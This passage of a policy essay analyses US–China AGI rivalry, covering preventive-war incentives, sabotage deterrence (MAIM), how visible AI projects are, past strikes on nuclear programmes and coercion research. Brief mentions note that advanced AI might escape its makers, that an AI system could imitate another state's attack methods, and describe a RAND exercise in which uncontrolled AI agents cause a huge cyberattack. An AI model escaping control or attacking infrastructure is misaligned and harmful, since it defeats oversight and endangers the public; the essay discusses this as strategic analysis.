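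The formula above suggests part of the reason, though this is an inference, not the study's explanation. A leader with a monopoly that expects its rival to catch up is also a declining state. Suppose it has a 0.85 probability of winning a war now. If war destroyed nothing, an expected fall of 0.02 would be enough to make it attack, whereas the laggard in the example would attack only if it expected a fall of more than 0.055. A state that is already likely to win is harder to satisfy with concessions. The difference is smaller when war is destructive. If each side expected its chance of winning to fall by 0.30, the monopolist would start a war that destroyed up to 21 percent of the benefits, and the laggard one that destroyed up to 18 percent.

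No state has ever had AGI, so the study's findings are reasoned judgments about scenarios. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of the laggard's position. They doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power to stop a seemingly harmless activity, particularly when many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think states might risk nuclear war to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

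### How China seems to see the stakes

Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, though one might expect it to if its leaders thought American superintelligence would end their independence. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

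The lack of an obvious race has several possible explanations, and each implies something different about Chinese threats. Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming, in which case they have no reason to risk a war over it. They may believe it is coming but lack the chips to compete, which would make sabotage more attractive. Or they may expect to do well in second place.

Mueller calls this last possibility a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expected to use the technology better. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use an AGI built by a private company.

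He offers both ideas as possibilities and does not claim that Beijing has adopted either. He also finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they started a disastrous war out of desperation.

The security minister's warning about Chinese infrastructure, which Gunitsky reported, fits any of these explanations. Public statements are also poor evidence of private fears. A government has reason to exaggerate its alarm if it wants its threats to work, and to seem relaxed if it wants to keep copying American models. Fearon identified this other problem in 1995, that states gain by misrepresenting what they know and how much they care. The available signs are more consistent with China expecting to manage in second place than with it expecting subjugation, but they come mainly from foreign analysts reading its public behavior.

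### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be what happens to the gap between the two countries once AI systems do most AI research. If the laggard stayed about six months behind and that gap gave the leader no more of a military advantage than it does now, Mazarr's view would look right. If the same gap began to produce large differences in weapons, Hendrycks and his co-authors would have the better case. It would also help to know how long it takes to turn a new model into working military equipment, because a long delay gives the laggard a chance to respond.

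No test before a war could show that a disarming strike would work. The leader couldn't be sure that it would, or prove it to the laggard, for the same reasons that Fearon thinks such a strike would be unreliable. This doubt should make the leader cautious, but the laggard can't be sure that it will.

China's preparations would be better evidence of its fears than its speeches. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would probably disperse its warheads, isolate its command systems and look for new ways to deliver its weapons. When Russia worried about American missile defenses, it developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense can stop. But China could expand or protect its arsenal for other reasons, so the timing and details would matter.

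The Russian example also shows that a state can respond to a feared loss of power by rearming instead of attacking. But Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Fearon thinks nuclear countermeasures can remain effective, but they could be very expensive for a laggard that had to replace its defenses after every advance in AI.

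Mueller gives beliefs more weight than Mazarr does, arguing that stability depends less on the actual speed and effects of AGI than on what leaders expect of them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence for this from exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to a rival's AGI breakthrough or similar developments. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The participants were Americans in an exercise, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis.

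Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from the RAND study of preventive attack that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, explaining the technology to policymakers could be dangerous, though keeping them ignorant seems worse.

Better information can sometimes lead to war. Powell cites Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they faced an enemy they were unwilling to satisfy, and they went to war. Clear evidence that AI would give the leader lasting dominance could likewise lead a laggard to fight instead of making concessions.

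The laggard can judge what it stands to lose partly from what the leader says. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders may dismiss this as a slogan. If they take it seriously, second place looks worse to them, and their threats become easier to believe.

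## Whether a rival's AI project can be seen and stopped in time

A laggard that expects subjugation may be willing to risk a war, but to stop the leader's project it must also notice the dangerous step, reach the project, and set it back long enough to matter. The leader can ignore the threat if it thinks the laggard will fail at any of these. Visibility matters to the leader too, because its progress can't discourage a laggard that can't see it.

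### What shows from outside

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM partly on the view that a state could easily sabotage a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the state would know when to do it. He argues that outsiders can track computing power, chips and data centers fairly well, but have much more trouble tracking new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data, which may matter just as much. Satellite images can reveal a large data center and roughly how much capacity it has, but not what its chips are computing.

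His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their best models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it.

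Spies inside a laboratory might do better, but they would be reporting on something the developers don't fully understand themselves. David Abecassis points out in his essay for MIRI that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training by giving it better tools. And since general improvements in programming also help with AI research, even a model from a project that doesn't look suspicious can bring a recursion closer.

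Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic that a rival's progress can be seen. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they assume that other governments will notice breakthroughs, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicize their achievements. They add that a state could use this public activity to hide military work. Their assumption seems sound for models that companies sell, but weaker for models that companies use only for their own research, where a recursion would begin.

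Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival's AI work more easily than the United States can. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, which gives a foreign intelligence service a lot to watch, but their security is lax and American society is open. Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which faces few limits on counterintelligence. These companies often release open models, but this only partly helps outsiders.

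Arnold presents this as an American disadvantage. It also implies that the laggard's leverage from commitment tactics depends partly on how open the leader is. China can see enough of the American frontier to make a threat of sabotage plausible. If China led, the United States would have to threaten projects it could barely see.

### False alarms and missed signals

A false alarm leads a state to sabotage a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. A missed signal lets a dangerous project succeed, for example if spies fail to notice that a rival has adopted a powerful new architecture.

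Without better information, a government can miss fewer dangerous steps only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the laggard reviews its evidence every three months, with a 5 percent chance each time that the leader has begun the dangerous step. Each source of intelligence raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the leader has begun the step and 10 percent of the time if it hasn't.

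| When the laggard acts | Chance of catching a real step at one review | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a false alarm within three years if the leader never takes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source raises an alarm | 80% | 30% | 72% |
| Two independent sources agree | 64% | 77% | 11% |

In an earlier example, a state that would suffer 40 units of harm from a rival's breakthrough and 10 from war should strike if it thought a breakthrough was more than 25 percent likely. A single alarm is enough to meet that threshold, although seven out of ten such strikes would hit a project that posed no danger. If the state could still retaliate after a breakthrough, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure, and even two sources would not be enough. When both countries watch each other through a single source, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one has a false alarm within three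 years.

The second row assumes that the two sources fail for different reasons. Two agencies that both count chips would probably make the same mistake. A spy in a laboratory and a satellite over a data center would be a better pair.

Slow progress gives the laggard time to be cautious. If the dangerous step takes six months to become irreversible, the laggard gets two reviews, and the stricter rule catches the step 87 percent of the time. If it takes a few weeks, the laggard may get none. Arnold worries about a takeoff that lasts days or less, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. Delaney notes that the laggard's threat works best at intermediate takeoff speeds, because China may not react in time to a very fast takeoff, and the United States may never gain an advantage worth fighting over in a very slow one.

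Intelligence agencies can miss a real weapons program or believe in one that doesn't exist, and both happened in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret uranium enrichment program that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed. In 2003 the United States invaded partly because its agencies wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding that program. A rival's AI project may be even harder to assess, because a new algorithm is harder to detect than nuclear material.

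The leader has a reason to make these mistakes more likely. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced. A laggard would then have to wonder whether a quiet rival was progressing slowly or hiding its advances.

Arnold says there is a fine line between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets, so a leader that tolerated the watching would probably lose secrets too. This helps a laggard, whose agents can monitor and copy at the same time, but it gives the leader a good reason to shut them out.

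Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war but deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and that MAIM at least includes remedies, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Arnold objects that AI-assisted verification doesn't exist yet and might arrive only after development has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would also be dangerous. That is a reason to want better inspections, but it doesn't show that a threat of sabotage would work without them.

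### What deterrence by sabotage requires

For Delaney's three claims about MAIM to hold, China has to see what the Americans are building and understand how it would change the balance of power. He considers understanding this much harder than tracking the work. China's sabotage also has to delay the Americans by at least six months, and the United States has to be unable to continue in underground data centers or by spreading its training over many sites.

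Better intelligence would help with only some of this. If China were certain to recognize the danger, Delaney's overall estimate would rise from about 25 percent to 36 percent, because he assigns each of the other two claims a 60 percent probability.

He also points out that the claims affect one another. If Washington thought that China would attack and that the United States would then back down, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Racing in secret would be a problem for MAIM, because its threat is meant to restrain AI projects but could lead a country to hide them instead.

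Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that sabotage of AI projects lacks four of them and that the other three are doubtful.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does AI sabotage have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A clear event to respond to | No | AI progress is gradual |
| Attacks that are visible in time | No | Projects may be secret, and rivals may misjudge even public ones |
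| An identifiable attacker | No | An AI system could imitate another state's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could destroy |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Unclear | Developers can rebuild data centers or move their training |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | Advanced AI might escape its makers |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | No | Few people yet think in MAIM's terms |

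Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM disables projects in advance and so does not need surviving forces or a known attacker. A defender of MAIM made a similar point in a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, saying that the two seemed to treat MAIM as a promise to answer one AI attack with another. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard of success, in which MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

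This reply removes the rows about attribution and surviving forces, but it makes the row about visibility more important, because a state that plans to act first has to recognize a danger before it does any harm, while a state that plans to retaliate can wait until it has been hit. The same defender conceded that limited visibility and uncertain results make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought neither was a serious problem while laboratories had terrible security and only a few frontier data centers existed.

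Abecassis would move the red line to something much easier to detect. States could threaten to act against the making of advanced chips, or against large concentrations of them in data centers, long before anyone trained a dangerous system. This would give the laggard more time, but it would also forbid activity that most governments consider ordinary business, and he admits that it would delay some of the benefits of AI. A leader would probably resist this limit more than a ban on recursion, because it would be giving up more.

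### How a leader can weaken the threat

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches. He applies them to both countries, though the leader has more to protect.

The first approach is protection. A state can hide its projects, harden them, defend them actively, or build spare capacity. It can also strike the attacker's weapons first, at the risk of starting the war it wants to avoid. Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise, because the defenses are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the state pays for them whether or not an attack comes, and they may slow its own progress. A few unprotected weak points can waste much of the effort, since the attacker can choose where to strike.

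Concealment makes the dangerous step harder to detect, hardening makes the project harder to reach, and dispersal limits how far a single attack can set it back. If each step up in capability takes four times as much computing power, as in the earlier example, a leader that loses one of five equal sites falls back only about a sixth of a step. The laggard would have to destroy three-quarters of the leader's computing power to push it back a whole step.

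That calculation assumes the leader can shift its work to the remaining sites immediately. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralized, and a leader that ran its most important project at a single site could lose much more.

Defenses are better at deterring attacks that require a large sacrifice from the attacker than attacks that require a small one. Suppose the laggard gains 10 units if sabotage succeeds. If it must give up 5 units to attack, attacking makes sense only when the chance of success is above 50 percent. If it must give up only 0.2, any chance above 2 percent is enough. Defenses that cut the chance of success from 60 percent to 30 would deter the first attack but not the second. Mueller makes the general point that denial works only if attacking requires more than a small sacrifice. A leader can therefore expect minor sabotage to continue even if it has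 made a decisive blow impossible.

Mueller's second approach is retaliation. It may cost less than protection, especially for a state that already has powerful armed forces, but it works poorly against attackers who expect to stay anonymous. Retaliating only against the rival's AI projects may not be enough, because, as Mueller notes, a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker program to destroy the stronger one. To deter such a state, the leader has to threaten something else it values, and that threat is less credible if carrying it out would escalate the conflict.

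Reassurance, the third approach, gives a rival more reason not to attack. The leader could share some technology, open its projects to view, or even leave its data centers exposed on purpose. Mueller warns that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." The United States would also find it hard to stay deliberately vulnerable, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and much of it is redundant. Some measures avoid the trade-off between deterrence and reassurance. For example, better tools for tracing cyberattacks make retaliation more believable without making a rival less secure.

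A leader that hides its progress from saboteurs also hides it from a laggard it might hope to discourage, a drawback that other forms of protection don't have. The leader could try to reveal its results and hide its methods, for example by publishing test scores. But the scores might alarm the laggard, and a laggard that fears subjugation is more likely to sabotage the leader's project than to give up.

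The leader's algorithms are much easier to hide than its data centers. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that data centers are massive and hard to hide. The laggard will therefore often be able to locate the leader's data centers before it can tell whether it should strike them.

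A leader might stay quiet while its project is vulnerable and reveal it once it is too late to stop. A laggard that expected this would treat silence as a warning. To get around this problem, the defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney proposed threatening any rival that starts building a large underground data center. Construction is easier to see than a breakthrough, but the leader might be digging only because it had seen other data centers bombed, so the threat could punish a state for defending itself.

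### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

States have tried for decades to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons by sabotage or force, and analysts still disagree about how much time this gained. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had helped Iraq build. Israel's government said the attack kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that Iraq's program later grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons program. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

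The Stuxnet worm destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that it and related operations had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in 2013, found little sign of such a delay in the inspection records and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the same period.

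The clearest success came in September 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. But the reactor was detected late. American officials said afterward that construction had begun around 2001 and that the reactor was nearly finished when Israel bombed it. Israel didn't acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to deny that the reactor had existed and to avoid retaliating.

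In June 2025, Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked to the press, put the delay to Iran's program at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild its main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium. The strikes damaged the program but made what remained harder to monitor. About eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

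These cases support Abecassis's view that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. But delays may matter more in AI than these cases suggest. A country that builds a bomb two years late still has the weapon, whereas a much shorter delay in AI could end the United States' lead.

The cases are a poor guide to whether a laggard would attack. In each, the stronger state struck a weaker one that was trying to catch up and had no nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM relies on a laggard attacking the leader. When China was the weaker state, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking its nuclear program but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

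In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear program or seriously considered it. They found this more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country building the weapons was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests clearly diverge, but the third condition fits an American attack on a Chinese project better than the reverse. By analogy, the leader has at least as much reason as the laggard to find threats of sabotage useful.

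### Data centers under attack in 2026

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 are the closest thing to a wartime test of attacks on computing infrastructure. They were the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to the Uptime Institute, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data center zones in the United Arab Emirates.

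Amazon separates these zones so that if one fails, the others can take over, which helps in a fire or a power failure. But AP reports that the zones in any region lie within 100 kilometers of one another, and that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. An enemy with enough drones can hit several zones at once.

The damage lasted longer than early reports suggested. On March 3, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged", while AP reported later that day that work in the Emirates was progressing. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon still had no date for restoring the sites. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that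 some customers permanently lost data in both countries.

If the damaged buildings had housed a frontier AI project, an outage of more than six months would have met Delaney's standard for serious sabotage. But closing a building doesn't necessarily stop the work done there. Banking apps and other services in the region went down, yet AP found that the disruption was localized, and Amazon could send its customers to other parts of its 39-region network. The Emirates also relaxed its rules to let some organizations move their data abroad, Hindustan Times reports.

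A frontier developer, by contrast, could keep copies of a trained model in several countries at little cost, so an attack would be unlikely to destroy them all. Replacing tens of thousands of scarce chips would be much harder, and spare capacity on that scale may not exist. The attack would therefore do more to delay the leader's next model than to deprive it of its current one.

The most useful lesson for a trailing power may be that Iran hit American property without hitting American soil. A leader that builds AI data centers abroad for cheap energy and easy permits gives its rivals targets they can attack with less risk of all-out war. The leader could build at home instead, where an attack would be far more provocative, but it would lose the cheap energy and easy permits.

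## How weaker sides have fared in crises, experiments and simulations

The argument that commitment tactics favor the trailing power assumes that a state with more to lose will hold firmer. The payoffs used earlier to illustrate this were invented, so the assumption should be tested against how weaker sides have behaved. Past military crises, laboratory games and simulated AI emergencies offer some evidence, though none of it comes from a real contest over advanced AI.

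### Threats by weaker and stronger states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 threats that states made to force another state to change its behavior. It includes only cases in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened military force. Sechser counted 87 of the threats (41 percent) as successful, meaning that the target complied in full.

| Challenger | Threats | Success rate |
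|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less on its military than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 13% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 40% |
| Was not a democracy | 145 | 42% |

A demand that the leading AI power halt its training runs would be a threat by a weaker challenger, so the 60 percent in the second row looks very good for the trailing power. But weaker states can't risk making threats often, and they probably choose their disputes carefully. Suppose a weak state succeeds 70 percent of the time when the target cares little about the issue and 20 percent when it cares a lot, while a strong state succeeds 80 and 30 percent of the time. If the weak state makes threats only when the target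 cares little, and the strong one makes them equally often in both kinds of dispute, the weak state succeeds 70 percent of the time and the strong one 55 percent. The record would then make strength look like a disadvantage, even though it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in both kinds of dispute.

The list also contains few cases that resemble the United States and China. Of the 242 challenger-target pairs, only 20 set one major power against another, and 16 set a minor power against a major one. "Weaker" here can also mean a state that spent slightly less on its military.

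Sechser also left out cases that matter for AI. If a state seizes an island and then warns the previous owner to drop its claim, he counts the warning as deterrence, because the owner can comply by doing nothing. His list therefore omits the fait accompli, the leader's most promising tactic, so the low success rates of strong states aren't evidence against it.

He also excluded warnings against steps that the target had not yet taken. In 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. China was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons. American forces crossed anyway because the United States didn't believe the warning, and Chinese troops entered the war within weeks.

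In the table, threats with a show of force, such as mobilizing troops, succeeded four times as often as threats without one. This may be partly because states that mobilize are more serious to begin with. Democracies did no better than other governments, although theorists have expected leaders who answer to voters to bind themselves more easily. Sechser concludes that publicly binding oneself may not work better than paying for visible preparations. This suggests that a trailing AI power would persuade the leading one more with an expensive, visible cyber force than with a speech about red lines.

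### Why strong states' threats fail

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the failures of strong states to the value their targets place on reputation. A state that gives in shows others that it can be pushed around, so it wants compensation for the damage to its reputation. A challenger can provide that compensation by offering payment or by demanding less, but a strong challenger is more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation and to offer too little.

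His example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory to protect Leningrad from a German attack, including a naval base at Hankö and islands in the Gulf of Finland. Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would tolerate losing, at one point asking repeatedly about islands on a map, but the Finns would not tell them. Stalin thought they would not dare to fight, so he reduced his demands very little, and in November he invaded.

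Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the Winter War. Finland, the weaker side, held firmer than Stalin expected, but it ceded more territory than he had first demanded and did worse than if it had accepted his original terms.

Strong states may also fail because they ask for more. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, models a threat as a single demand, with war if the target rejects it. To illustrate his argument, suppose the target owns something worth 1. War would do the target damage worth between 0 and 0.4, with every amount equally likely, and the challenger doesn't know the amount. The target accepts any demand no larger than the challenger's chance of winning plus that damage.

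| Challenger | Chance of winning a war | Its cost of war | Its best demand | Chance that the target accepts | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Stronger | 70% | 0.05 | 0.88 | 56% | 0.78 |

The stronger challenger fails more often because war would cost it little, so it can risk a larger demand. If war cost it 0.20 too, it would demand 0.80 and succeed 75 percent of the time. Despite failing more often, it has an expected payoff more than twice that of the weaker challenger. Strong states can therefore do very well from making threats even if few of them succeed, and a leader in AI might often be refused and still come out ahead.

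In the same model, a reputation for toughness helps a laggard. If the target's cost of war could be no higher than 0.2, the stronger challenger would cut its demand from 0.88 to 0.78, and the target would accept 63 percent of the time. Sechser therefore expects threats to succeed more often against resolute targets, because challengers demand less of them. Resolve can get a laggard better terms even if no crisis is recorded as a victory for it.

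*Coercion, Survival, and War* examines thirty crises since World War II, all between the United States and much weaker states. It attributes the weak states' resistance to concerns about survival, since a weak state has little reason to accept a demand that could destroy it. The book suggests that American leaders sometimes knowingly made such demands because a refusal would make going to war easier politically and diplomatically.

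This record is closer than the others to the situation of a laggard that expects subjugation, and it supports the idea that such a state would refuse to yield. But refusing a demand doesn't necessarily change what the stronger side does. In 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam stayed, and the United States overthrew him.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

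In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two articles that seemed to contradict each other but asked different questions. Matthew Kroenig found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely than other states to make successful compellent threats.

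| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises | More than 200 compellent threats by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Advantage | A larger arsenal than the opponent's | Having nuclear weapons |
| Success | Winning the crisis | Getting the target to comply |

Depending on these choices, the same event can count as a success or a failure. In 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq refused, so the threat failed, but American forces then expelled the Iraqi army, so the United States won the crisis. A state can also win a crisis by defending what it already has, without making a compellent threat, and Sechser's list omits such cases.

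The cases also differ in how believable a nuclear threat would be. Sechser found only six successful threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, and the challenger could plausibly have been invoking nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat to France in 1956. A crisis between two nuclear powers always carries some risk of nuclear war, so the size of their arsenals may matter more there.

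In a blog debate on the two articles, Kroenig (2013) argued that the coding of his rivals' data must favor weak states. Their results implied that states without nuclear weapons were better at coercion than states with them, and that weaker conventional forces also helped, which he called "bizarre." A reader who checked the online appendix replied that conventional strength had a significant effect in only 1 of 69 statistical models. Kroenig counted seven, and added that having nuclear weapons significantly lowered a challenger's chances of success in 10 of 29 models.

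Another reader suggested that weak states avoid crises they expect to lose. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled this out, but the blog's editor couldn't find that in the appendix and doubted that anyone could fully rule it out without an experiment. Kroenig is right that a surprising result is a reason to check the data. But he didn't identify any case that Sechser had miscoded, and the bargaining model above shows how strong states could fail more often even if the coding is correct.

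Later studies disagree. Downes and Glaser (2024) take a middle position in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 percent of the time and expect that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage makes success more likely. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, restates the skeptical view that these weapons are of little use for coercion.

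*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics, so findings depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) challenges four cases that advocates of superiority often cite: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. It argues that these advocates have neglected declassified documents or read them selectively. Kroenig's study has only about fifty pairings, so reinterpreting a few famous crises could change its result.

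Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal reduces what a state expects to lose in a nuclear war, so the state can accept a greater risk of one. An AI lead would help in the same way only if it made war less harmful to the leader, for example through better missile defense. In the earlier illustration, halving the leader's loss from war would raise its critical risk from 10 percent to 16 percent. That would be enough to outlast a laggard that expects to remain a secure second, but not one that expects subjugation, whose critical risk is 43 percent.

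### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It neither attacked the Soviet nuclear program nor forced Moscow to abandon it. None of the six successes on Sechser's list comes from those years.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which would have had to accept inspections while the Americans were still armed, rejected the plan and continued its own bomb program. It also took considerable risks with its conventional forces, blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain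 as a signal, although they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

The American nuclear monopoly was of limited use. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1948 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, which was tested in 1949. By Powell's reasoning, a state that expects its advantage to last has less reason to fight now to preserve it. Some people still proposed using the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

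The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a state that alone has superintelligence, and it doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. The Soviet Union neither obeyed the United States nor acted as though it had lost, but it didn't stop the United States either. It caught up, in part because its first bomb closely followed the American design that Soviet spies had obtained.

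The episode also counts somewhat against RAND's judgment that attacks to preserve a monopoly are more likely than attacks to prevent one, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly and did not attack to keep it. But this is a single case, and nuclear weapons did not help their owner invent better weapons. An AI system that sped up the development of its successors could increase the leader's advantage while the laggard was trying to end the monopoly.

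### Unequal players in the laboratory

Experiments can remove some of the uncertainty about why people chose to fight, because the researcher sets the payoffs. The simplest relevant experiment is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but Sechser notes that people often reject offers they consider unfair.

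This supports the view that a weaker side will hold firm even when that leaves it worse off, though it doesn't mean the weaker side will demand everything it could get. Most responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment asked for only about half. A laggard's threat may therefore be more believable when the laggard demands limits both sides could regard as fair than when it demands that the leader give up its lead.

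Weaker players behave differently in contests, where each side pays for its own effort and neither can veto the result. Shogren and Baik found that underdogs often chose their best reply to a favorite who had moved first, which in Dixit's theory means competing less hard. Together, these experiments suggest that a large effort by the leader may discourage a laggard that can only compete, but that a laggard able to spoil the outcome for both sides, as it could with effective sabotage, may refuse terms that would leave it better off than a fight. This is an inference across separate experiments, none of which tested the comparison.

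Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the problem of shifting power directly. Participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue. He predicted that a greater likelihood of continuing would lead to more wasteful outcomes, because a player who is growing weaker has more to lose when there are more rounds to come. The results supported this prediction, whereas many other experiments find that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

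The earlier example of a declining laggard shows why. Its chance of winning a war falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and the example assumes that war destroys nothing. If there is only one later round, the laggard loses 0.30 by waiting, and the leader can make up for this by conceding up to 0.55 more today. If there are two, the laggard loses 0.60, which is more than the leader can offer. The longer the laggard expects to live under the leader's power, the more willing it is to fight. A lasting AI monopoly would be an extreme case, while an advantage that expired with the next generation of models would give the laggard much less reason to fight.

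These results apply to governments only by analogy. Students playing for small sums don't risk their lives, and players in the ultimatum game don't have to persuade a cabinet. The experiments can show that an incentive affects people in the expected direction, but not how strong it would be in Beijing or Washington.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment closer to the actual rivalry, which asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. Greater power made a challenger's threats more credible but its assurances less so. Strong states' threats may also fail, then, because targets have more reason to expect further demands from them. A growing lead could therefore make the laggard harder for the leader to coerce, at least until the laggard could no longer resist.

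### Simulated AI crises

Predd and colleagues at RAND describe four two-hour runs of a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, part of the Day After AGI series. In each run, 10 to 16 players took the roles of senior American officials advising the president. They first faced a huge cyberattack whose source the government couldn't identify. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it.

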